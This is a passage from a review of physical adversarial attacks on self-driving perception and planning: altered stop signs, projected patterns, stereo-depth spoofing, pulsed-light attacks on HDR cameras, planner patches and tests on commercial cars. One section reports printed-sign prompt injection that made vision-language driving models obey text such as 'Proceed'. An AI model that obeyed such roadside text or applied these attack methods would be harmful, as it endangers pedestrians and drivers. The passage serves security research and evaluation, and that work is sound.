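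Their camera pointed almost straight at the page, and software used markers in the corners to straighten and crop each picture. A car's camera is moving and has no such markers to work from. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement would defeat these attacks. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed them at reduced size and photographed the prints from two distances. From half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered by one method and 65% of the unaltered signs. From a metre and a half, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

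They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a real stop sign, to a real sign and drove towards it. YOLO misread an altered sign in only two frames, both times as a sports ball, which they thought was probably an ordinary error. A car that took a majority vote over its frames would therefore recognise the sign. They wrote that adversarial examples might end up "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could make a pattern that worked from most views.

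Their evidence was weaker than the claim in their title. At a metre and a half, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. When they designed the changes against a traffic-sign classifier and tested the prints on YOLO, one method became more effective with distance. From half a metre, YOLO found 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones, but from a metre and a half it found only 7% and 30%. They had also designed every attack for a single image. The experiment was a fair test of whether such attacks happen to keep working when the view changes, but it couldn't show how well an attack designed for changing views would work.

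Other specialists objected at once. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow, one of Kurakin's co-authors, said the results showed that the altered signs did interfere with the detector. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University expected a more sophisticated attacker to use a pattern made for different angles. Within about a week, Athalye (2017) had produced one, which he described in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI. He started with a picture of a cat that a network took for a desktop computer, though enlarging it by just 0.2% made the network recognise the cat again. He then optimised the picture over many random sizes, rotations and positions, and the network made the same mistake at all of them.

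Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed objects designed to fool image classifiers, including a turtle meant to pass for a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from all around it, Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 and a turtle in only two. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs. These results showed that a change of angle does not always defeat an attack. They are weaker evidence about distance, because the farthest simulated camera was only 1.2 times as far from the object as the nearest, whereas a car that approaches an object from 50 metres to 10 covers a fivefold range.

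Eykholt and colleagues tested real road signs from a wider range of positions. They photographed a stop sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), and filmed it from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles an hour. With stickers on the sign, one classifier read it as a speed limit in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled. A second classifier, with stickers designed for it, did so in 12 of the 15 photographs and 87.5% of the frames. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same position, so ordinary errors did not inflate the figures.

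But in the tests by Eykholt's team, a person had cropped the sign out of each image before the classifier received it. The Illinois group raised this problem in a second paper in October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). A classifier gives a picture one label, on the assumption that it contains one main object. A car needs a detector, which must find the sign in a cluttered scene and draw its own box around it. Cropping and resizing each sign by hand removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector's boxes are often slightly off-centre, which could disrupt an adversarial pattern. Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on photographs and videos that Eykholt's team had shared with them. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

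This was a good objection, and a further test by Eykholt and colleagues addressed part of it. When they cropped the signs loosely and at random, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label less often, in 70% and 60% of cases, but still got the sign wrong in 90% and 100%. Off-centre boxes alone could not explain why the detectors performed so well. The rest of the scene may have helped them, since it can include clues, such as a pole or a junction, that are missing from the close crop given to a classifier.

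Two months later, the Illinois group settled the broader question themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They designed patterns using frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs, a method close to what Athalye had recommended. They printed three of the designs, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. The two milder designs made little difference, but with the most extreme one, Faster R-CNN found the sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby. This comparison is rough because the ordinary sign was smaller. The background mattered a great deal. Against trees, the detector found one version of the extreme design in 1 of 35 frames and the ordinary sign in 29. At close range against open sky, it found the same design in 22 of 24 frames.

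They also compared coarse and fine patterns. Halving an image's resolution and then restoring its size removed the effect of all ten of their single-image attacks. For a digital pattern designed to work across many frames, the same treatment raised detections only from 1 in 110 to 8 in 110. Blurring from distance should therefore do little to weaken such a pattern, but the pattern is large and obvious. Attacks confined to a small patch of the sign mostly failed.

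Eykholt's team reported success with small patches that same month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) and gave full results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They attacked YOLO v2, which scores 1,805 possible boxes in every image, so hiding a stop sign requires pushing the stop-sign score below the threshold in all of them. The team therefore designed the pattern to lower the highest of these scores across simulated changes of size, position and perspective. A poster covering the whole sign hid it from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers alone hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. In a transfer attack, the poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

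By then few people could maintain that a moving viewpoint protects a detector, but it was still unclear whether it protects a car. Eykholt and colleagues showed their effect at up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) and left moving vehicles to later work. At 50 km/h even an emergency stop takes about 12 metres on a dry road, so a car that had detected the sign from farther away would already be braking when it came within that range. A detector that misses a sign in 72.5% of frames still finds it in 27.5%, which may be enough for a tracker. None of these experiments used the software of a car on sale to the public.

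### Surfaces, light and signals

Physical attackers can alter surfaces, the light that falls on a scene, or the signal that a sensor measures. Their choice affects how close they have to get and how long the attack lasts.

Surface attacks include posters, stickers, patterned clothing and solid objects with unusual shapes. They need no power and stay in place until somebody removes them. The surface has to alter something the sensor measures, so a printed colour that fools an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal camera, which records heat. Most research has concerned visible light, and infrared attacks have drawn attention only recently, according to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026). Lidar depends on shape and reflection rather than colour, so attackers have to build an object instead of printing a picture.

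An attacker with a projector can change how a sign looks without touching it, and can turn the projection off once the target has passed. But the attacker needs a line of sight to the sign, and daylight can wash out the projection. Earlier projector attacks usually worked against only one model and one camera position. *CAPAA* (2025) describes a method that combines the gradients of several classifiers to find a pattern that fools all of them, much as expectation over transformation averages over views.

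Signal attacks interfere with a sensor's measurements. Lidar times how long a laser pulse takes to return, so a false pulse that arrives at the right moment makes it record a point where there is nothing. False radio echoes can do the same to radar, or change the speed it measures for a real car. Sound can blur a camera's picture. Electromagnetic interference can distort a sensor's output, and it is close to a digital attack because it may act on the sensor's circuits while they are recording.

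Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) classify attacks differently in *SoK*. They sorted 48 studies of attacks on automated cars into patches, three-dimensional objects and signal spoofing, and counted images projected onto signs as spoofing. They found that attacks on cameras mostly use altered objects, and that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras. Attacks on lidar and radar more often interfere with the signal and assume white-box knowledge. They concluded that attacks using altered objects are more accessible and easier to repeat at scale than those that interfere with signals. Most of the studies, though, tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some tested them on real objects outdoors.

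The attacker's goal matters as much as the medium. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, but it may fail if the car has already detected the object, because trackers tolerate a few misses. An appearing attack makes the car detect an object that isn't there, and the tracker can help by filling the gaps between false detections. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) included this effect in their analysis in *SoK*, a separate survey of 121 papers, noting that tracking can turn an intermittent error into a lasting one. They also warned that fooling one component does not guarantee harm, since the error still has to survive sensor fusion (combining readings from several sensors) and planning.

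### What the physical attacker gains

A digital attack changes the pixel values in a car's camera image, so the attacker first has to get into the car's computer. An attacker with that access might be able to send false commands to the brakes instead, and would have little use for an adversarial example. Eykholt and colleagues argued in 2018 that digital attacks on cars implicitly assume control of the camera or its data, and that it is more realistic to assume the attacker controls only objects in the scene. The usual computer protections, such as encryption and signed software, do not stop an attack that uses a sticker on a sign, because the camera records the sticker correctly.

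Every car that passes an altered sign is exposed to it. Suppose 5,000 cars a day use a junction and one in 50 runs a model that the sign can fool. The attacker gets 100 chances a day from one evening's work. If the attack makes a car run the sign on 1% of those approaches, it succeeds about once a day. A low success rate is therefore enough for an attacker who doesn't care which car is affected. A projector or a signal attack would make more sense for someone who wanted to stop a particular car.

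A physical attacker, however, has to visit the site and may be recorded by a passing car's cameras. The altered sign remains as evidence, and engineers who find it can photograph it and train the next version of the model on the images. Physical attacks are also harder to test in advance. A digital attacker can try a million variations overnight, while someone with a printed sign has to wait for a suitable car and may never learn how its software responded.

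*Motivating the Rules of the Game* points out that an adversarial attack on a stop sign takes far more effort and skill than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. One answer is that drivers are likely to notice and report a bagged sign, because it misleads them too. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another attack on Faster R-CNN, suggests that a person would probably notice its altered stop signs but not be fooled by them. A sign that people still obey may stay up for weeks. But carmakers already need cars that can handle a junction where the detector finds no sign, because wind knocks signs down and some junctions never had the signs they should have. A car that slowed down because its map showed a junction would be safer whether the sign was bagged, fallen or adversarial.

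## Laboratory and simulation experiments on driving

By 2018 researchers could use stickers to hide a stop sign from a detector, but they had not connected the detector to a car's brakes. Later experiments tested more of the driving system, from the light entering the camera to the path the car takes.

### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and works out distance from the difference between their views. A nearby object shifts more from one view to the other than a distant one does. This shift, the disparity, gives the distance Z:

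Z = fB / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the disparity in pixels. For example, if f is 700 pixels and B is 12 centimetres, an obstacle 10 metres away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels.

To find the disparity, software takes a small piece of the left image and searches the same row of the right image for the best match. Most surfaces offer only one good match, but evenly spaced stripes offer many, because each stripe looks like its neighbour. *DepthVanish* (2025), a study of attacks on stereo depth, writes the problem as

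C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch between the two pieces, x is the position in the left image, s is the spacing of the stripes in pixels and n is any whole number. If the stripes in the example are 4.2 pixels apart and the software matches a stripe with the wrong neighbour, the disparity becomes 12.6 or 4.2 pixels, and the obstacle appears to be 6.7 or 20 metres away. The same slip can move it 3.3 metres closer or 10 metres farther, because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

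Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use repeating patterns, without machine learning, to control the distance a stereo camera reports. On one commercial camera, the ZED2, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They attributed the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample and calibrate their images. They also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. The deep-learning models had a similar weakness.

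The team then tested the attack on driving, according to University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a simple pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the automated car's perception system placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. Half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving framework. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h. A car at that speed travels 5.6 metres in half a second, so this attack is much easier than hiding a stop sign, which has to stay hidden for most of the approach.

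An obstacle that seems too close causes a needless stop, whereas one that seems 20 metres too far away could make a car brake too late. Braking late would usually be more dangerous, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues report the needless stop as their driving result.

A simple repeating pattern doesn't always distort the distance estimate, either. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with such a pattern was 7 metres away, and the estimate was 7.1 metres. The two studies are compatible if the pattern's spacing has to suit the camera, as the sampling explanation would suggest.

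Fences and other evenly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker, as the University of Florida points out, so the weakness is a safety problem as well as a security one.

An attacker who can touch the camera can also tamper with its lens. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and a clean cover over the other. The camera then registered a dense false surface much closer than the real one, although the scene had not changed. The clean second view did not prevent the error because the software calculates depth from both views together. However, the attacker has to reach each car individually.

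### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) to keep detail in both the bright and dark parts of a scene. A common method is to take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, assuming the lighting stays the same. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes how Domeke, Kühr and colleagues violated that assumption with a pulsing lamp. Some exposures captured more of the lamp's light than others, and the merged image came out too dark, too bright or low in contrast, depending on the camera.

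A bright lamp can dazzle any camera, so the team compared the pulses with a steady light of matching brightness and with a lamp flashing at random rates. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of frames under the pulses were at least 80% darker than under either other light. The camera also turned on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all 10 trials with the pulses and in none of the 20 with the other lights. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, but only a quarter were that much darker than under random flashing, so part of the effect on the phone came from flashing in general. A camera with no HDR running also lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames, though it rarely lost 80%.

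Only one of the eight platforms was a driving system, the comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The team aimed the lamp at it from 3 metres straight ahead while the vehicle was parked. A traffic cone appeared darker by at least half in 23.0% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian only appeared brighter. OpenPilot's display showed a green path on an open road and a red one when something was in the way, but it showed neither under the pulses. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal state and state that the test does not establish a failure of detection, planning or control.

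In the simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was slight in daylight even at close range. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. The attack therefore seems better suited to targeting a security camera, or a car waiting at a junction at night, than a moving car, unless the lamp is mounted on the vehicle ahead.

### Posters that detectors read as signs

Text-to-image models give attackers a new way to design an appearing attack. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used one to make posters that a detector reads as a stop sign or a speed limit but most people do not. Their method exploits a difference between the features that people and detectors rely on. When the researchers generated stop signs without the word "STOP", people recognised only 19%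 of them, while the detector accepted 82%. When they removed the usual shape instead, the detector accepted 62%.

Researchers used one detector, YOLO v5, to design posters that would make it report false traffic signs. They printed the posters 60 centimetres wide and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of frames overall. For a false speed limit, the rate stayed above 96% in sun, cloud and darkness. For a false stop sign, it fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

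The posters also transferred to six detectors they were not designed for, which reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames in sunshine. In a separate test on digitally altered images, an older attack that adjusted individual pixels succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for, but in at most 20.4% on any of seven others.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the new design for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life, so passers-by might well find the posters odd.

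Ma and colleagues then tested the attack on a complete driving system in CARLA. The simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, and never stopped for any of three earlier designs. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In outdoor tests, the older pixel-based design worked only from about 15 metres, while the new one worked from as far as 30. The simulated car needed that extra distance to react. The simulated runs all used the same scene and counted any stop as a success, whether or not it would have caused a crash.

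### Why hidden signs caused no violations

In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues asked in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* whether published hiding attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They tested five combinations of attack and detector, including Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on YOLO v2. Their copy of those stickers hid the sign in 61.0% of frames under the original outdoor conditions, close to the 63.5% that Eykholt's team had reported.

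Wang's team printed full-size signs, placed them beside a real road and filmed them along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. Earlier researchers had usually moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car doesn't do. The team then ran the detectors on the video and measured how often each one found the sign in each distance range.

They then built these rates into a simulated car. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the real frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted 60% of the detections at that distance. The rest of the software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control of the kind used in OpenPilot. The car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour (40 to 56 km/h).

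The sticker attack had the highest component-level success, at 71.2%, but the car did not run the sign in a single run with any of the five. One reason is that 71.2% is an average over nine bands of distance, and in the farthest five YOLO v2 could not find even an unaltered sign:

| Distance | Unaltered sign found | Altered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
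| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% |

In the four nearest distance bands, the attack hid the sign in only 35% of frames on average. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

The tracker provided further protection. Wang and colleagues list typical settings, in which a tracker adds an object after three or four detections in a row and drops it only after five, six or even 40 misses in a row. One of the other attacks left YOLO v3 still finding the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles an hour had to start braking. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that six given frames in a row all miss is

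0.096⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

or less than one in a million. Even if the attack hid the sign in half the frames, the chance would be under 2%.

The tracker helps an attacker trying to make a false sign appear. At night, the false stop sign made by Ma's team succeeded in 47.8% of frames. If those successes were independent, it would take about 35 frames on average to get the four in a row that a tracker might require, or a little over a second at 30 frames per second.

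To hide a real sign for long enough, an attacker has to suppress it almost continuously from the point where the detector could first find it to the point where the car can no longer stop in time. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for that stretch of road. They also gave more weight to distant views, because a car approaching at a steady speed records far more frames in which the sign looks small. (The number of frames at a given apparent size s is proportional to 1/s².)

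Component-level success rose moderately. On YOLO v5, for example, it went from 41.0% to 62.3%. But the simulated car, which never ran the sign under the original attack on that detector, now did so in 80% of runs at 30 miles an hour and in all runs at 35. At 25 miles an hour, it did so in only 10%, even after a further adjustment to the design. A slower car can stop in a shorter distance, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where it was weakest. The violation rate averaged 72% across the six reported combinations of detector and speed.

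The original result of zero also depended on the car's setup. When the researchers varied the tracker and the brakes, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all of them with gentler braking. A car that brakes gently has to start braking earlier, when the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. Hiding a pedestrian was easier than hiding a sign. When the pedestrian wore a published T-shirt design, the simulated car hit them in about 47% of runs, and redesigning the pattern for the critical stretch of road raised this to 82%.

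Deleting detections at random probably made the tracker look more reliable than it would be on a road. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, and a tracker is more likely to drop an object when misses are close together. But a real car might have protection that the experiments did not test, such as a stored map showing the stop sign or a lidar that detects the pedestrian.

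### Planners that choose from a list of paths

Some newer cars may have no separate tracker to filter out a perception error. Many recent end-to-end planners start with a list of possible paths, use a network to score each one from the camera images, and choose the highest-scoring path. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four such planners, some of which choose from thousands of paths. None of the four applies a separate safety check to the chosen path, so an attacker only has to make a dangerous path score higher than a safe one.

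The researchers had white-box access to the planners. They designed patches to affect many scenes at once and pasted them digitally onto other vehicles in recorded driving images. They scored the planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. It counts collisions that are the car's fault and cases in which the time to collision (how soon the car would hit something if nothing changed) falls below a safe limit. For comparison, the team repeated the test with patches of random texture.

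| Planner | Collisions: no patch / random / designed | Unsafe time to collision: no patch / random / designed |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% / 2.2% / 13.6% | 4.9% / 7.1% / 22.8% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% / 9.2% / 10.7% | 9.5% / 9.3% / 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% / 2.6% / 9.1% | 2.7% / 2.6% / 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% / 0.7% / 2.9% | 0.8% / 1.0% / 2.6% |

The designed patch affected DiffusionDrive by far the most. The main danger was a collision with something ahead. The patch did not make that planner leave the road more often; its off-road rate was 1.9% without the patch and 1.2% with it. In a separate analysis of one drive, the off-road rate stayed at zero for all four planners, but the other rates were multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the analysis covered only about a dozen scenes.

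The results for the random patch also show a problem with the usual way of counting successful attacks. The patch succeeded between 42% and 55% of the time by the researchers' measure, but it hardly changed the collision rate of three of the planners.

Digital attacks did much more damage. When Bouzidi and colleagues slightly changed the front camera's recorded image in an attack aimed at the car's movement, DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.0% to 38.4%. An attack with the same limit on the size of the change, but aimed at increasing the planner's training error, raised the rate to 21.0%. Another, aimed at disrupting the network's internal description of the image, left it at 1.0%. As with the redesigned stop signs, the attack aimed at the car's movement was the most dangerous.

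In NAVSIM, other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the car does, and the planner receives no new images as it follows its chosen path, so these were not closed-loop tests. A real car replans several times a second and may have separate emergency braking, so it could recover from some of these mistakes. But a real patch on the vehicle ahead would stay in view and could spoil the new plans too. Pasting the patch into the images also avoids the printing and lighting problems that weaken real patches.

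### Printed instructions for vision-language models

Vision-language models take in images and text and reply in text. Developers hope these models will help cars handle rare situations, because they can draw on general knowledge as well as recorded driving. In DriveLM, a research system, the model answers a series of questions about six camera views before the system chooses what the car should do. Since the model can read words in the images, anyone beside the road can add text to its input by holding up a sign.

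In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed words could change these decisions. In one scene, the car waits while pedestrians cross in front of it. A sign reading "Proceed" did not make the car move, but the same word did after the researchers changed the sign's colours. They searched for effective wording and colours by querying the model and noting its answers. This is a black-box attack, though it assumes the attacker knows the developer's written instructions to the model.

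The signs made GPT-4o give the attacker's chosen answer in 81.9% of cases on images that the search had not used, compared with 2.1% without a sign. InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, gave the attacker's chosen answer in 51.3% of cases with a sign and 33.1% without. InternVL was therefore unreliable even without an attack, and the reported spread of about 15 percentage points on each figure makes the sign's effect uncertain. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

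Burbano and colleagues suspect that the signs worked better on GPT-4o in new scenes because GPT-4o recognises text better. If they are right, improving a model's ability to read could make it easier to mislead. The team also printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robot car directed by a vision-language model, and reports success rates above 87%. The still-image tests measured the model's answers rather than a car's movements, and a model that answers wrongly on one image might answer correctly on the next.

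These signs don't quite fit the definition of an adversarial example, because the model reads them correctly, as a person can, and its mistake is to obey them. Cars can't ignore all written instructions, because drivers have to follow temporary signs at roadworks, so a model has to determine which signs have authority.

### Tests on small vehicles

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small research vehicles that steer by a single camera. Each attack had ten runs, and each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. Most of the attacks assumed that an intruder was already inside the vehicle's software. The only physical attack projected false lane lines onto the track.

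The projected lines shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale. When an intruder replaced the steering values directly, the shift was 0.72. A digital adversarial attack shifted the steering by 0.42, but calculating it on the vehicle's computer also cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The slowdown may have caused some of that shift, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the altered images on the model.

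Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that false lane lines can also look real to people, and a human driver might follow them too. The vehicles moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second under steady artificial light. Above 3 metres per second, their normal steering became so unstable that the effects of an attack were hard to distinguish. Even so, the experiment showed that changing the scene in front of a real camera could alter a moving vehicle's steering, an effect that a simulator can only approximate.

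### What simulators and test tracks leave out

Simulators let researchers run tests that would be unethical on a road, such as driving a car at a pedestrian its detector can't find. Simulated tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues justify their choice of simulator by citing earlier work in which its results closely matched physical tests of the same set-up.

A typical experiment has only ten runs. By the zero-failure formula, an attack that fails in all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, and one that succeeds in all ten could have a rate as low as 74%. Wang's team also used only one simulated city, at noon on a sunny day, so even a thousand runs there would provide little evidence about attacks on a wet road at dusk.

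Researchers also choose where to place the attack and can adjust it until it works. Domeke's team could hold a lamp 3 metres in front of a parked car, but an attacker on a public road would have to find such a position without being noticed. The attacker would also have to guess how the carmaker's tracker works and how hard the car brakes, two settings that made a large difference in the stop-sign simulations.

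The experiments also leave out human drivers. Someone supervising a Level 2 system might brake for a stop sign that the software had missed, or might fail to override a needless stop in time. The harm from a needless stop also depends on the traffic behind. A driver who is following one second behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard will hit the car in front if it brakes to a standstill, but may not if the false obstacle disappears after half a second and that car releases its brakes. Counting how often the car brakes does not distinguish between these outcomes.

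## Tests on cars sold to the public

Carmakers don't let outsiders read their software, so researchers have to obtain a commercial car and drive it past an altered sign to learn how it responds. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, made the first large measurement of this kind, testing four car models. They counted only two earlier teams that had tried printed patches or posters this way, each on a single model.

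### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

Wang, who had led the 2023 simulations of hidden stop signs, borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the makers, the researchers name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they used. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs, and one read both, giving five sign-reading functions to attack.

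The team tried six altered signs against each of the five functions and made three drives for each of the 30 combinations. The signs came from three published hiding attacks: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. The team designed each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, then used it against the cars as a black-box transfer attack.

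The researchers drove on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles an hour (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or just after it passed a speed limit sign.

All the cars showed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs. They used Eykholt and colleagues' stickers and Zhao and colleagues' method, both against the stop-sign function of the car that read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer attacks. Jia and colleagues' method, which had fooled a commercial car in their own paper, fooled none of these four.

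Wang's group had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the original teams had published code, but flaws in the rebuilt versions don't explain the difference. On the detectors they were made for, the rebuilt attacks hid the sign in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

The comparison is still loose, because the original papers mostly counted frames and Wang's team counted dashboard displays. When the team tried their copies of the attacks on six other research detectors, the sign was hidden in 39.1% of frames, so part of the fall from 51.6% was unrelated to commercial cars. An attack that keeps a stop sign off the dashboard also doesn't necessarily keep the car from stopping, since the driver loses a reminder but may well stop anyway.

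The low speed probably made the attack harder. At 5 miles an hour the car took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres, roughly six times as long as at 50 km/h, so the camera had many more chances to detect the sign.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes every car sold by the five candidate brands, even the brand they didn't test, and rests on the assumption that one model can represent everything its maker sells. If the untested brand is Toyota, the share falls to about 19% even on that assumption.

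### Cars that remember signs

To find out why so few attacks worked, the team parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds and removed the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there, displaying a stop sign until they passed the spot or a new speed limit when they reached it. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. Wang and colleagues call the longer memory "spatial memorization" because it lasts until the car passes the sign's location, however long that takes.

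A memory like this is useful to drivers. A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so a car that reads the sign from a distance has to store the limit until it gets there, even if a lorry blocks the view in between.

It also changes what an attacker has to do. A single detection is enough to store a sign, so a hiding attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. An appearing attack needs to work at only one. Suppose there are ten such moments on an approach, and that they are independent. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability

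0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

while an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The attack that usually fails is nearly twice as likely to achieve its purpose as the one that usually works.

Wang and colleagues built two measures on this reasoning, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = ∏ hᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/nvt)

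The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the stretches of road are multiplied together. The distance over which the detector can normally find the sign is d, divided into n equal stretches, and hᵢ and aᵢ are the shares of frames in stretch i in which the hiding and appearing attacks work, respectively. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest glimpse it needs to store a sign. The exponent is the number of such glimpses that fit into one stretch. At 54 km/h, a car travels 15 metres a second, so if it needs a glimpse of 0.2 seconds, it has one chance every 3 metres, or ten chances over 30 metres, as in the example above.

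When the team applied the hiding measure to the three attacks, on the detectors they were designed for, the results dropped sharply:

| Attack | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Estimated system-level success |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

A hiding attack fails if it is weak over even one part of the car's approach to the sign. Jia and colleagues' method hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car with this kind of memory would almost certainly store the sign.

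The new measures can also reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues had published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack was about three times as successful when counted by frames on the detector it was made for. By the new measures, the appearing attack scored higher, at 87.6% against 45.1%. The gap was wider on the six other detectors, at 64.2% against 12.4%.

These estimates depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the carmakers knows. The parked-car test showed only that one second is long enough. In the example of the car at 54 km/h, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment has an 81% chance of succeeding overall if the car needs a full second, but a 1.5% chance if it needs a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the whole range of t and over three speeds.

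The moments aren't independent either, because neighbouring views are so alike. If they were perfectly linked, the hiding attack in the example would succeed 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the appearing attack 10% instead of 65%. Real cars presumably fall somewhere between. Linking changes the size of the gap between the two kinds of attack, but for the same success rate at each moment, an attack that needs only one success can never do worse than one that needs to succeed every time.

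### The car without the memory

The car without memory was not the easiest to fool, which suggests that memory is not the main reason hiding attacks fail on commercial cars.

| Car and sign | Remembered a sign for 60 seconds | Altered signs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
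| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Car 1 did not retain the sign through the wait in any trial, yet it resisted all six attacks. The attacks fooled only Car 2, which does retain signs. The shortest wait was 20 seconds, so Car 1 may store a sign for a few seconds, as an ordinary tracker does. Even so, its perception model must have recognised the altered signs well enough to display them. Car 2 must have failed to recognise two of the designs, since a single stored detection during those 22 seconds would have put the stop sign on the display.

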